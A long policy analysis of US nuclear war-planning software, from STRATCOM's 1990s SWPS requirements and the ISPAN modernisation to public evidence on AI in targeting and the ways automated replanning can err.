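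The idea's weakness is that an assignment can stay the same for years and then become wrong. Suppose analysts find that a bunker is harder than they thought. The bunker has not moved and the missile assigned to it still works, so the pairing looks stable although its damage expectancy has fallen. STRATCOM was also proposing to rely on past assignments just as the target base was shrinking rapidly after the Cold War. A reviewer would need to know what event removes a pairing from the nucleus, and how often the staff compares the plan with one built without the nucleus.

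STRATCOM decided on the planning process first and then worked out what software it needed. It concluded that the main planning programs, including the one that allocated weapons, would be adequate once its programmers had improved them. It planned to move them from an IBM mainframe to networked workstations, cut the roughly 20 million lines of code and replace the databases. The decision to keep the allocation program supports the evidence from the 1980s that the allocation calculation was not what made planning slow. The review was free to discard the old programs, and would have had a strong reason to replace that one if it had been causing the delay.

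### When the clock starts and stops

STRATCOM measured speed by the number of missions planned in a given period. The speed targets are secret, but the notes define what the planning times include.

| Type of planning | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| New deliberate plan | Final guidance arrives from the Joint Chiefs | Mission data are ready for units to load |
| Maintenance | STRATCOM learns of the change | Mission data are ready for units to load |
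| Adaptive plan | National guidance arrives | The plan is complete, though perhaps not approved or sent to the forces |

These times exclude any changes to software or databases that planners might need before they could start. STRATCOM also expected planners to use the programs in ways that "the original designers of the software may not have envisioned", and unfamiliar problems are the most likely to need software changes. If programmers spent ten hours on such a change, planners took 24 hours to complete the option, and approval and distribution took another six, the President would wait 40 hours for an option with an official planning time of 24 hours.

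The average number of missions planned per day also may not show how long it takes to plan an urgent one. A staff that finishes 100 missions together after ten days has the same average as one that finishes ten every day, but only the second could have the most important mission ready after one day.

The performance goals rested on assumptions about the workload. The system had to serve about 140 planners: 30 in targeting, nine in quality review, 50 in weapons assignment and 50 in analysis. STRATCOM expected no more than about 55 to use it at once. It also assumed guidance no more complex than the 1993 guidance behind SIOP 94. A later administration that asked for many more limited options could not assume that the system would still meet the same times. Faster planning also would not help much if information about new targets arrived late, and STRATCOM noted that the intelligence system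 would have to handle new targets as well as the planning system did.

### What counts as a good plan

STRATCOM wanted a plan at least as good as the one its existing system produced, but it set no numerical target for quality. It reasoned that damage expectancy and similar measures depend on the available forces, the enemy and the guidance, none of which the software controls. Planners would use past results to judge whether the new plan was good enough for the problem they faced.

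The rule is reasonable because average damage expectancy may fall, even with better software, if the President asks for a much harder attack. But it also makes poor software hard to detect, because planners can attribute a worse result to a harder problem. A reviewer could determine which was the cause by giving the old and new systems the same weapons, targets and guidance, then comparing the plans. The released requirements do not include that test.

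The factors in the quality table are redacted or illegible, but the table's notes show that some came directly from the Joint Chiefs' guidance and others from STRATCOM's own manuals or the planners' experience. The list of abbreviations suggests that STRATCOM may have measured "consequences of execution" and several forms of damage expectancy, including an average for installations. For many years the staff had reported the plan's results only as damage expectancy, and STRATCOM wanted the new system to provide other measures too. It also wanted planners to see how well an option met its objectives before it was finished, so that they could correct it.

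STRATCOM deliberately did not combine the factors into a single score, or "overall quality objective function". According to the notes, the weight of each factor depends on the situation, including whether planners are working in peacetime or a crisis. Planners would decide how to trade one factor against another.

An optimisation program needs numerical weights for those trade-offs, including the value of a weapon held in reserve. In 1994 a planner could make the trade-offs case by case, with the guidance in mind. A designer who later automates them has to set the weights in advance, which STRATCOM's own experts had declined to do.

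STRATCOM asked for guidance to be easy to change. Where practicable, planners were to enter it as rules that the programs would follow, so that programmers did not have to write it into the code. This would make it quicker to respond to a new President's instructions. Two runs of the same program may therefore follow different rules, so anyone checking a plan needs the rules used in that run.

The staff had to back up the central server every day, keep a copy of each week's work and maintain a running three-week record. Planners could use these copies to recover lost work or find out when an assignment changed. The released text does not require a record of who changed an assignment or why.

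### Missions the weapons can accept

A plan can score well on every measure and still contain a mission that a missile cannot fly. Planners call it a "field abort" when a weapon's fire control system rejects its mission data as infeasible. STRATCOM set a limit on such rejections, but the figure is secret.

For land-based missiles, the software had to produce target, timing and execution data that worked with the launch crews' existing computers and the forthcoming REACT consoles. Submarine data had to work with the software that prepared submarine missile missions at the Navy's centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Crews of both types of missile also needed clear instructions and enough time to make updates, both for options prepared in a crisis and for those in the standing plan.

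A low rate of field aborts shows that the missions are physically possible, but not that they are the ones leaders wanted. If a clerical error replaces installation A with installation B and the missile can reach both, its computer will accept B. Someone has to compare the loaded target with the approved plan to find that mistake.

Less is public about the requirements for bombers, but the rest of the document gives some of them. The software had to exchange data with the separate systems that planned cruise missile flights, tanker support and the detailed missions at bomber bases. In several cases STRATCOM would accept data carried on tape, though it preferred an electronic link. It also wanted a new program to plan reconnaissance flights. The program would have to show which targets each attack option had struck and which enemy defences had probably survived. The results of the flights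 would update the target databases, and planners would need these updates to choose targets after a first attack.

All of this depended on realistic weapon data. STRATCOM required each weapon's actual characteristics, or the best available model of them, instead of the nominal values a designer might use to test a program.

### Available, but not always running

SWPS had to be available for work at any hour on any day. STRATCOM measured this with a formula that excluded planned downtime:

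availability = (total time − planned downtime − unplanned downtime) ÷ (total time − planned downtime)

If the staff shut the system down for 20 hours of planned maintenance in a 720-hour month and it fails for another seven, its availability is 693 ÷ 700, or 0.99, although it ran for only 96 per cent of the month. With 200 hours of planned downtime and five hours of failures, its availability would still be 0.99, but it would have run for less than 72 per cent of the month.

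The formula is reasonable for judging reliability, since staff can do maintenance when nobody needs the system. However, STRATCOM's definition of planned downtime included installing and checking new software, which would happen often during a modernisation programme. A crisis might begin during an installation, so to judge readiness a reviewer would also want the total hours out of service and the time needed to cancel planned work and restart.

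STRATCOM also accepted that different equipment would be critical at different times. The work was done in steps, so a fault in the analysis programs might do little harm while the staff was still choosing aimpoints. Planners could borrow equipment or move to another room, and availability was considered satisfactory as long as they met the schedule.

The backup arrangements were better suited to a fire or a power failure than to a nuclear attack. Batteries and diesel generators supplied backup power to the two buildings at Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha, that housed the system. If the mainframe failed completely, planners, programmers and database specialists would take the latest tapes to another site and continue a limited set of tasks there. They would have little chance of getting there in the half hour before an attacking missile arrived.

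STRATCOM planned to rely on other command centres in a war, including airborne and mobile ones. It wanted them to use the same planning software where practicable, with inputs and outputs compatible with existing command systems in every phase of a conflict. Moving programs from a mainframe to workstations helped because workstations could fit in a vehicle or an aircraft. This was a practical answer to Jackson's concern about the loss of headquarters, but the released text does not specify how much planning those centres had to be able to do after an attack.

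### What the modernisation delivered

Duncan (1996), in *J5 Warfighting Vision*, a STRATCOM paper for a meeting with industry, described a funded three-phase programme to introduce new computers, transfer the planning programs to them, and then create a single new database. He expected SIOP planning times to fall by 66 per cent. DOT&E's *Strategic War Planning System (SWPS)*, an entry in the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 1998, expresses the same aim as a cut from 18 months to six, and adds that planners should be able to develop limited options in as little as 24 hours. It puts the programme's cost at $188 million.

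Duncan also listed the dangers of the changeover. For a short period planners would have to maintain the current SIOP on the old system while building the next one on the new system. Some programs would not be fully compatible with the new database. STRATCOM had already cut staff in expectation of the new software and could not get those people back if it was late.

The new database was the clearest success. SWPS had kept its data in 24 separate databases, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that STRATCOM merged them into one and cut the kinds of data tenfold. If separate databases disagree about whether a weapon is available, the allocation program may use a weapon that the damage analysis leaves out. A single database prevents this, but a wrong entry in it reaches every program that uses it. STRATCOM had anticipated that risk and called for strong control over changes to the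 database.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the time to develop a SIOP fell from 18 months to 15. The objective for the completed system was still six months, so STRATCOM had achieved a quarter of the reduction it wanted. The later phases might have brought larger gains, since STRATCOM had said from the start that it would not get the full benefit until it had modernised the programs, computers and databases together. The federation also reports an expected 26 per cent reduction in personnel, worth more than $13 million a year. At $13 million a year, those savings would take over 14 years to cover the $188 million cost, so the case for the programme depended heavily on speed and new capabilities.

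In July 1997 the Air Force's test centre tested the system's missile-planning component during actual SIOP work. It mainly measured planning time and the percentage of field aborts. DOT&E reports that the component performed as required throughout the test and that users thought it much better than the old system. The shortcomings concerned document production, "error abatement" (reducing errors), complexity and software documentation.

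DOT&E did not regard these problems as major, but they made the work harder to check and correct. A planner who finds the system too complex may miss a mistake, and a programmer with poor documentation may introduce one while fixing something else. The test also covered only missiles and gave no evidence about bomber routes, planning in a crisis, or the timing of missiles and bombers together.

Testers were then to evaluate the whole system during the development of SIOP 2000. Data collection began in July 1998 and would take about 14 months, but initial operation was planned for October 1998. STRATCOM therefore expected to start relying on the system about 11 months before data collection ended. Under the 1994 requirements, STRATCOM's commander had reserved the right to declare when the system was ready.

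### From SWPS to ISPAN

Planning for regional wars remained slow. The Air Force's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002) describes the processes for helping regional commanders choose nuclear or conventional options as "very manual" and unable to meet expected demand. The Air Force requested $1.9 million for automation in 2003. Operating and maintaining SWPS cost about $45 million in 2001. At that rate, four years of operation and maintenance would cost nearly as much as the whole modernisation programme.

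In 2003 STRATCOM became responsible for missile defence, information operations and conventional strikes anywhere in the world. Its planning software, SWPS, therefore became the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN), which had to plan for nuclear, conventional and "non-kinetic" weapons (those that do not rely on physical impact or explosion). Its purpose had widened from producing one nuclear plan to comparing very different ways of achieving an objective.

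Plan quality is harder to judge when the options have different kinds of effects. Planners can use damage expectancy to compare two nuclear weapons aimed at the same bunker, but not to compare destroying the bunker with disabling its communications for a day. To make the second comparison, the planning software would need some account of what the President wanted to achieve, or people would have to make the comparison themselves.

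STRATCOM also changed how it introduced software. According to *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)*, a Pentagon test report, the Defense Department approved the first block of the modernisation in July 2004 and the Air Force chose a contractor the following month. The contractor was to deliver five versions, with about six months to develop, test and report on each. Officials approved the first block without an approved test plan because the competing proposals differed too much to settle the details. The nuclear plan had to remain in production throughout, so testers had to check that each version had not broken functions that already worked.

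Frequent small releases make it easier to find the cause of a new fault than one large replacement does. But building a SIOP had recently taken 15 months. With a new version every six months, planners could use two or three versions while building a single plan, and no six-month test could cover the whole process from guidance to completed missions.

Blair and colleagues thought better planning software would not be enough. They found that the people involved in a strategic strike had no common network or shared picture of events, and that the existing networks were poor. They recommended a shared network for planners, decision-makers and supporting units, which they estimated would cost $250 million to build and $50 million a year to maintain. They acknowledged that this was a major departure from the older approach of specialised, independent communications designed to keep working through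 a nuclear war. A shared network could give planners better information but would need extra protection, so they allowed another $100 million to make STRATCOM's connections robust and secure.

By February 2006, when the Air Force set out its plans in an *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006), ISPAN was already producing OPLAN 8044, the successor to the SIOP. The Air Force planned to spend about $115 million on development from 2005 to 2011, half of it in 2006 and 2007. The first block of development would begin work on optimisation, workflow and decision support, and add the planning of conventional missions. The second would continue this work and start improvements for mobile command centres and military units. STRATCOM expected regional commanders' demand for planning to grow tenfold by 2007, and wanted to meet it without more staff. Because these plans are now 20 years old, they are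 better evidence of what STRATCOM wanted from automation than of what its present software can do.

### Requirements a reviewer could check

The gaps in the right-hand column below reflect omissions from the public text. STRATCOM may have covered some of these points in passages that remain secret, but it deliberately left out an overall quality score.

| Requirement | Stated publicly | Missing from the public text |
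|---|---|---|
| Speed | When each planning clock starts and stops; a new SIOP in six months and limited options in as little as 24 hours, according to DOT&E | A limit for the whole time from a President's request to a ready weapon; the time for one urgent mission |
| Plan quality | A plan at least as good as the old system's, as judged by planners; damage expectancy and other measures | A minimum score, weights for the factors, or a comparison of old and new software on identical inputs |
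| Consistency | Shared data; missions compatible with the weapons' computers; a limit on field aborts, though the figure is secret | A check that identical inputs give the same plan; a rule for removing outdated pairings from the stable nucleus |
| Traceability | Daily backups, weekly copies and a three-week record; calculation of how changes affect the plan | A record of who changed an assignment, the reason, and the rules and software version in use |
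| Survivability | Backup power, an alternate site, and compatible software in mobile command centres | The planning capacity that must survive an attack; the time allowed to resume work elsewhere |

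## What AI is being asked to do in nuclear planning

Computers were allocating weapons and estimating damage for the US war plan long before officials began talking about artificial intelligence. By 2006 the Air Force was planning to add optimisation and decision support to ISPAN, STRATCOM's planning software. A claim that "AI" helps with nuclear planning could therefore refer to a decades-old method or to a product released this year. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know what kind of software it refers to and whether planners use it.

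### Four technologies under one name

Four kinds of software could share the work. Suppose new satellite photographs show that a garage for mobile missile launchers is empty. A learned model, a program that picks up patterns from many examples, detects the change and flags it for an analyst. A rule-based expert system applies rules written by specialists, for instance that a garage without launchers leaves the target list unless it holds repair equipment. An optimisation solver finds the best new use for the weapon assigned to the garage. A language model, a learned model that produces text, drafts a page comparing the old and new attack options for the officer who has to approve the change.

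People have to check each type of system differently. A planner can recalculate a solver's score from the formula and can read an expert system's rules. A learned model has no such rules, so testers measure how often it is right on sample cases. The result is less reliable if those cases differ from a real crisis. A language model can omit or invent a target in a well-written draft, so the officer has to compare the draft with the plan.

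In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They describe the AI in NC3 so far as narrow, meaning that each tool does one well-defined task. Two examples, neither of which revises attack plans, are early-warning systems that use rules to identify missile launches and Pathfinder, a program that combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches North American airspace.

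Language models might also help at the start of planning. In 1994 STRATCOM wanted planners to enter guidance as rules that its programs would follow, and a language model could draft those rules from the Secretary of Defense's text. But an instruction to limit civilian harm would have to be written as either a cap on that harm or a penalty for it. Because the two can produce different plans, someone with authority over policy would have to review the draft.

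### RAND's air-targeting adviser

In the early 1980s RAND built a prototype expert system, the tactical air target recommender, for the Pentagon's research agency. It was meant for conventional attacks on enemy airfields, but its users had to decide which targets mattered most, which part of each to strike, and with what, much as nuclear planners do.

*TATR* (Callero, Jamison and Waterman, 1982) describes a program that gave each airfield a threat index based on the number and type of aircraft there, their distance from their targets and the condition of the base. The program listed the most threatening airfields. For each part of an airfield, such as the runways or the fuel stores, it then calculated how many attacking aircraft would achieve the required damage expectancy. It ranked the attacks by benefit per aircraft, which was the threat index divided by that number. The user could change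 the plan and have the program recalculate it.

In one sample run, an airfield had a threat index of 2,088, and three aircraft had a 71 per cent chance of doing the required damage. Because that was above the program's threshold of 70 per cent, the program counted the whole threat as removed and gave the attack a score of 2,088 ÷ 3, or 696. At 69 per cent, the same attack would have scored zero, but a user who saw only the ranking would not have known about the threshold.

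RAND wrote the rules in a programming language close to English so that targeting officers could read them. One rule barred a type of aircraft from attacking airfields more than 60 nautical miles away, and when the program rejected an aircraft under this rule, it could show the user the reason.

RAND also separated the settings according to who could change them. A "policy file" held rules from higher authorities, such as political limits, that targeting officers were not authorized to change. A "user file" held settings the officers controlled, including the desired damage expectancy. A nuclear planning system could separate its settings in the same way, but damage goals would belong in the policy file because the President's guidance already includes them when it reaches planners.

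The program's handling of missing damage reports would be more dangerous in nuclear planning than in a conventional campaign. If the user entered no report, the program counted every planned strike as carried out, with the estimated damage achieved. A later report could correct this in a conventional campaign, but after a nuclear attack the report might never arrive, and the program could leave out targets that were still standing.

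Callero and colleagues thought the formulas were probably too simple to represent real situations, and that the program might overstate how well anyone could measure enemy operations. They noted that targeting officers still relied heavily on judgement. Their remedy was to work with more officers and rewrite the rules. This made improvement slow, but reviewers could see what had changed, whereas they would have to test a retrained machine-learning model to find changes in its behaviour.

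### What STRATCOM has said and paid for

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, according to Mishra and Reiner. In his March 2025 annual statement to Congress, STRATCOM's commander wrote that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions and that it needed data scientists to do so (Cotton 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). He saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the adoption still lay ahead. He also proposed using AI to detect intrusions into NC3 networks, which does not involve choosing targets.

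Cotton separately called US land-based missiles "rapidly re-targetable". He did not attribute this to AI, and the REACT consoles had already made retargeting much faster in the 1990s.

His successor, Admiral Correll, spoke about AI and planning in June 2026. The quoted words in the headline of DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* came from General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world. Reed said AI helped his staff generate options for Correll, who could then develop his own options sooner. The article describes this work as routing and asset management, including predictions of how weather and sea conditions will affect movements, although the headline could give the impression that STRATCOM was using AI to write nuclear attack options.

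This could still help with a nuclear bomber mission if the planners were waiting for a tanker, but it would not help them decide what the bomber should attack. Correll said that AI let his staff "accelerate decision loops" but did not say which decisions. He added that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about technology for its nuclear forces.

The spending records are just as vague. GDIT (2025), a defence contractor, announced a $1.5 billion contract for STRATCOM's computer network, with one base year and six optional ones. The company said it would integrate AI and machine learning into the command's "enterprise data". That term is too broad to show whether any of the AI will be used for the war plan, and AI may account for only a small part of the money.

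HigherGov's *Integrated Strat Plan & Analy Network (ISPAN)*, an entry on a budget-tracking site, lists an Air Force procurement request of zero for fiscal 2025. Work on the software may still have continued, because the research and development budget, which is separate from procurement, had paid for ISPAN's earlier work on optimisation. An AI project for ISPAN could be in that budget or in a classified one.

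### Adaptive targeting, step by step

The most detailed public account of how AI might revise nuclear targets comes from outside the government, in another IST primer, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025). They define adaptive targeting as updating and reprioritising targets as intelligence or battlefield conditions change. They expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, with targeting as a secondary use. Because much of NC3 is secret, they say they "inferred" the main functions of some subsystems and "connected the dots" about AI from open sources.

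| Step | What IST describes | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Software merges satellite images and other reconnaissance with past records to keep the target list current | US intelligence doctrine describes such databases; the continuous undersea surveillance in IST's example is a Navy concept |
| Dynamic analysis | AI ranks targets by threat, importance and position, and may suggest a different weapon | Inferred, partly from a 2012 paper on targeting at sea |
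| Dissemination | After people decide, networks carry the new targeting data to the forces | The shipboard network in the example exists; its use for nuclear retargeting is inferred |
| Real-time integration | The system changes the priority list automatically when it detects a change | Inferred; IST cites no source |
| Oversight and override | AI recommends changes and may prepare firing data; officers review and approve them before execution | An expectation about future systems |
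| Feedback | Sensors assess the results of a strike, and the system updates the targets again | Inferred, with a study of Ukraine's use of AI as support |

According to Saltini and colleagues, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review names adaptive planning as one of the five essential functions of NC3. They infer that AI will perform it by continuously generating and ranking strike options, and they cite a report that Hruby and Miller wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in August 2021. They cite the same report for their statement that such targeting is already happening in Ukraine and Israel "today". That report came out before both the 2022 review and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it is poor evidence for either point.

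They also see agreements between AI companies and US nuclear weapons laboratories as signs that AI is probably already entering NC3. OpenAI agreed to let cleared researchers at three laboratories test its reasoning models, and Anthropic worked with the agency that oversees those laboratories to evaluate its Claude model's performance and risks in the nuclear domain. The companies described this work as research and risk assessment. The laboratories look after the warheads, while STRATCOM writes the war plan, so the agreements are weak evidence about whether AI is used in targeting.

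Automatic changes to the target list need the closest examination. Suppose a learned model searches 10,000 photographs, ten of which show a missile launcher. It finds nine of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other photographs, or about 100. An analyst then has to check only 109 photographs instead of 10,000. But if the model automatically added a target for every flagged photograph, more than 90 per cent of the new entries would be wrong. IST includes human review before execution, but the officers may be looking at a list that the software has already reordered.

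The six steps also leave out most of the application stage, in which planners build missions. A system could rank a new target in a second even if no bomber could reach it safely. Unless the planning software also builds and checks missions quickly, the "real-time" list will include targets that the plan does not yet cover.

### What would carry over from Maven

The best-known evidence for large savings in staff comes from conventional targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled decision-support system. In 2022, a team of 20 did targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, had not gone especially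 well.

The two dates are 19 years apart, so better sensors, networks and ordinary software may account for part of the difference. Besides analysing data, Maven brings information from many sources into one place, lets users build their own displays and, once a person approves, sends orders directly to the artillery's command system. Much of the saving probably comes from people no longer having to find information, retype it and reconcile different versions.

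By early 2026 every US combatant command had Maven licences, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. STRATCOM is a combatant command, so it should have access. Having a licence does not show what STRATCOM's staff use Maven for, or whether it contains any nuclear planning data.

Planning air operations is closer to nuclear planning than artillery is. Under current US doctrine, planning a day of air strikes takes 72 hours. Planners match targets to weapons and weapons to aircraft, then arrange crews, tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. When they cannot find a suitable match, they go back and try a different combination. CSET proposes software that would show everyone which weapons, crews and tankers are available, allocate them, and write the detailed orders. CSET compares the allocation to delivery companies' scheduling, a problem suited to an optimisation solver. It says that AI cannot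 replace people's judgement in planning missions, and that the complete systems it proposes do not yet exist.

Nuclear bomber planning involves much of the same coordination, so gains in tracking tankers and preparing orders could carry over. Gains in sorting intelligence could also carry over. Transferring data directly between systems would prevent typing errors but would also remove a chance for someone to notice that a target looked wrong.

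CSET found that the main obstacle to its proposals was access to data, much of which individual units kept in slides and spreadsheets. STRATCOM could gain less from combining data, because it already got some of the benefit when it merged its 24 planning databases in the 1990s. It has more to gain where nuclear plans depend on other commands. Cotton wrote that US strategy requires planners to integrate non-nuclear capabilities into nuclear planning where these can help, and that STRATCOM was working with seven other commands on a process for doing so. Planners would need those commands' data on conventional weapons and cyber operations as well as their own.

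A hundredfold cut in staff would not carry over to nuclear planning, because STRATCOM's 1994 requirements assumed about 140 planners and such a cut would leave one or two. Nuclear planners also have only tests, exercises and simulations to learn from, whereas an artillery staff may see the results of its decisions within hours and correct a bad setting the next day.

Making one step much faster may shorten the whole revision only modestly. Suppose a revision takes 100 hours: 40 to collect and reconcile data, 10 to compute the allocation, 30 to build and check missions, and 20 to approve and load them. If AI makes the first step a hundred times faster, the revision still takes 60.4 hours. To save much more, planners would have to build missions faster or spend less time checking them.

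### How far each use has got

In the table, "fielded" means people already use the software, and "funded" means someone has paid to develop or install it. "Proposed" means an official or researcher has suggested the use, and "inferred" means outsiders have deduced it from indirect evidence.

| Use | Grade | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation software that allocates weapons in the war plan | Fielded | STRATCOM chose to improve its existing allocation program in 1994; its present software is mostly secret |
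| Rule-based missile warning and combined sensor data | Fielded | Described by Mishra and Reiner; neither use revises the plan |
| Maven for conventional targeting | Fielded | The 20-person team that CSET describes; STRATCOM's use of its licences is unknown |
| AI for routes and logistics that support STRATCOM | Fielded | The two commanders' own account in DefenseScoop, with no figures for time saved |
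| Expert system for airfield attacks | Funded | RAND's 1982 prototype, for conventional weapons only |
| AI in STRATCOM's enterprise data | Funded | GDIT's announcement; no stated link to targeting |
| AI to speed up decisions in nuclear systems | Proposed | Cotton's statement, which names no planning program |
| AI for the whole air tasking cycle | Proposed | CSET's case study, for conventional air operations |
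| AI that reranks nuclear targets as intelligence arrives | Inferred | IST's account, mostly from conventional examples |
| Language models that draft or compare nuclear attack options | Inferred | A possible extension of Mishra and Reiner's forecast that military AI will soon generate and evaluate courses of action in seconds |

The fielded uses are either older kinds of software or tools for tasks surrounding the nuclear plan. The two uses that would change nuclear planning most are at the bottom of the table. The grades describe public evidence and may understate what STRATCOM has, because secret programs could be further along.

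### Wider use or narrow use

Correll argues for wider use of AI by pointing to competition between countries. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he says that the first nation to fully and responsibly harness AI for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He argues that AI is already part of conflict, so the question is how to develop it so that it strengthens deterrence and preserves human judgement. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that, at the command's annual conference on deterrence, he also listed integrating AI among the tasks of nuclear modernisation.

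A missile's flight leaves leaders only minutes to decide. Saltini and colleagues, writing for IST, describe decision-support software as a way to ease the conflict between that deadline and careful thought. If software does in one minute what took a staff ten, the President could have nine more minutes to consider the result. That requires the staff to leave the saved time to the people deciding instead of using it to produce more options for them to read.

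Planners also make mistakes with existing methods. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and careful procedures. They argue that one shared set of data would prevent errors caused by planners working from different versions of a target list. A fair test of AI would therefore compare it with planners' current performance, including their errors.

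The case for narrow use comes largely from people who build or buy these systems. The security planners whom Mishra and Reiner describe wanted software they could verify. RAND's developers supported automated advice but distrusted precise scores based on weak knowledge of the enemy. In 1994, STRATCOM's experts declined to combine their measures of plan quality into a single number. These positions don't rule out learned models, but they favour giving them tasks whose results people can check, such as finding a changed building in a photograph.

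How much time AI saves depends on how long it takes to check its output. If an analyst can confirm a flagged photograph in a minute, a learned model can save days of searching. A comparison of two attack options can take much longer to check. Suppose a planner needs ten hours to write one and a language model drafts it in a minute. If checking every target and figure takes nine hours, the model saves less than an hour. A command that expects to save the full ten hours will have to skip most of the checking.

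Wider use would also make planners more dependent on the software. Correll wants new tools to become capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without", according to GovCIO Media. Nuclear planning would then require either the same tools in the mobile command centres that take over if Omaha is destroyed, or enough trained planners to work without them.

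## How automated replanning can go wrong

Fast planning software can apply a mistake to hundreds of weapons before anyone notices. The mistake may be in the data, the formula, or the goal planners gave the program. Officers may also accept a wrong answer because a computer produced it. An opponent may misjudge the software's purpose.

### Estimates that change when the target does not

Only one of the changes in Soviet hardness estimates that GAO described came from something the Soviets had done. An invented example shows how fast software could respond to a change that did not. One weapon is assigned to each of 100 silos of the same type, giving a damage expectancy of 72 per cent, and the guidance requires 70. An analyst then raises the estimated hardness of that type, and the figure for every silo falls to 56. The program assigns a second weapon to each silo, which raises the figure to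 81 per cent if the risks are independent, and takes those 100 weapons from less important targets. A year later, new test results restore the old estimate and the program returns the weapons to their earlier targets. Although the silos have not changed, the staff have built and loaded 200 missions, and 100 other targets have had less cover for a year.

The slow planning cycle of the Cold War gave some protection against retargeting weapons in response to short-lived changes in estimates. If an estimate rose in March and fell again in August, it might never affect a weapon, because the staff held large changes for the next annual plan. Software that replans every week would revise the targeting after both changes.

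A wrong hardness figure also skews the estimate in the same direction for every target of that type, so the error does not average out over many silos as independent weapon failures tend to. The error can also distort requests for better weapons or more of them.

Such an error is hard to trace because several organisations supply the data. In 1991 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated target hardness, the Defense Nuclear Agency described weapon effects, the Energy Department's laboratories projected yields, and the military commands provided reliability and survivability figures. A reviewer could ask for a list of reassigned weapons, sorted by whether the cause was a change in the target, in US forces, in the guidance, or only in an estimate. If many weapons were reassigned only because an estimate changed, planners can run the program again with the old estimate to see how much of the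 new plan depends on the revision.

The revisions rested on new research and intelligence, so many of them were probably improvements. That is a good reason to correct the damage estimate immediately, since planners gain nothing by keeping a number they know is wrong. But planners can correct the estimate without moving the weapons, and the case for moving them immediately is weaker.

### Effects missing from the model

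In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford researcher Lynn Eden describes how, for more than half a century, US planners calculated the damage from nuclear blast but left out the damage from fire, even though fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. Eden traces this omission to the Second World War, when American air officers concentrated on destroying particular installations with explosives. Governments then paid for far more research on blast than on fire. Blast became easier to predict, while fire remained little studied, so planners continued to regard it as too uncertain to include.

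Later researchers argued that mass fires from modern weapons were predictable and would often cause damage well beyond the reach of the blast. In the early 1990s the planning staff considered including fire damage but did not. Army and Navy officers had complained 30 years earlier that the first SIOP also left it out.

Suppose blast does the required damage within three kilometres of an explosion, and fire does it within five. Counting fire raises the area of destruction from 28 to 79 square kilometres. A program that counts only blast will assign more weapons to installations three to five kilometres away that the first explosion would probably burn down. It will also underestimate the harm to any civilians living there.

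Planners left fire out of their damage estimates because its spread depends on weather, season and building materials, and they wanted to count only damage they could rely on. That is cautious when estimating whether a strike will destroy a military target, but a cautious estimate of civilian deaths has to assume that the fire will spread. A planning system could therefore leave fire out of the first calculation and include it in the second.

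Communications are another example. GAO reports that the Secretary of Defense's guidance told planners not to assume perfect communications. But Hayes found that the probability of arrival omits the chance that a crew never receives a valid order, which has the same effect as assuming that every crew receives one.

To find effects that the model omits, a reviewer needs a written list of what the designers left out, with the reason for each omission and the name of the office that decided on it. Comparing the model's predictions with events that the designers did not use to build it also helps. Running the program more often will not reveal an omission, and neither will testing it with different values for hardness or reliability, because those tests change only what is already in the formula.

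### Meeting the requirement and missing the purpose

In November 1989 the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a major review of SIOP targeting, which ended in May 1991. Officials told GAO that the review had led to significant changes in the guidance but gave no details, though some participants later said more.

Franklin Miller, a civilian official, led the work in the Pentagon. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020), which draws on interviews with participants, Miller's team asked how the planners in Omaha decided how many weapons the guidance required. The team found that the planners did not calculate this number. They found targets for the weapons available. The allocation programs described earlier also assign all the weapons available, because an extra weapon always adds some expected damage.

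General George Lee Butler took over Strategic Air Command in January 1991 and studied the US nuclear war plan closely. In a 1999 speech he recalled that it involved about 12,500 targets and 10,000 weapons. He called it the "single most absurd and irresponsible document" he had ever reviewed, with the possible exception of the Soviet plan.

These are recollections, and Butler was campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons when he gave the speech. But Miller kept defending nuclear deterrence for the rest of his career. The claim that the targeting was excessive is more credible because two participants with such different views of nuclear weapons both make it.

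A plan can assign more weapons than the guidance requires even if every assignment looks reasonable. A program will not detect this excess if it counts only the weapons aimed at each installation and ignores the effects of strikes on its neighbours. Suppose the guidance requires an 80 per cent chance of destroying installation X, and planners give X two weapons that together provide exactly that. Planners have also aimed weapons at six neighbouring installations, and each of these strikes has a 30 per cent chance of destroying X too. If the risks are independent, X's chance of surviving all the strikes is 0.2 × 0.7⁶, or about 2 per cent. Without its own two weapons, X would still have an 88 per cent chance of being destroyed, which is more than the guidance requires.

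A reviewer who checks one aimpoint at a time could also miss the excess, which is easier to see when the weapons are added up by city or region. Planners can then remove groups of weapons, recalculate the damage from all nearby explosions, and ask whether the option would still achieve its objective. Whoever makes that judgment should know what the option is meant to persuade an enemy to do, because nobody can tell from damage figures alone whether the enemy would do it.

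The planners' defence is that they followed their instructions. Using several weapons also protects against unforeseen failures, and the target list reflected guidance from when the Warsaw Pact still existed. These points may excuse the planners, but software would follow its instructions at least as literally.

### Trusting the program's answer

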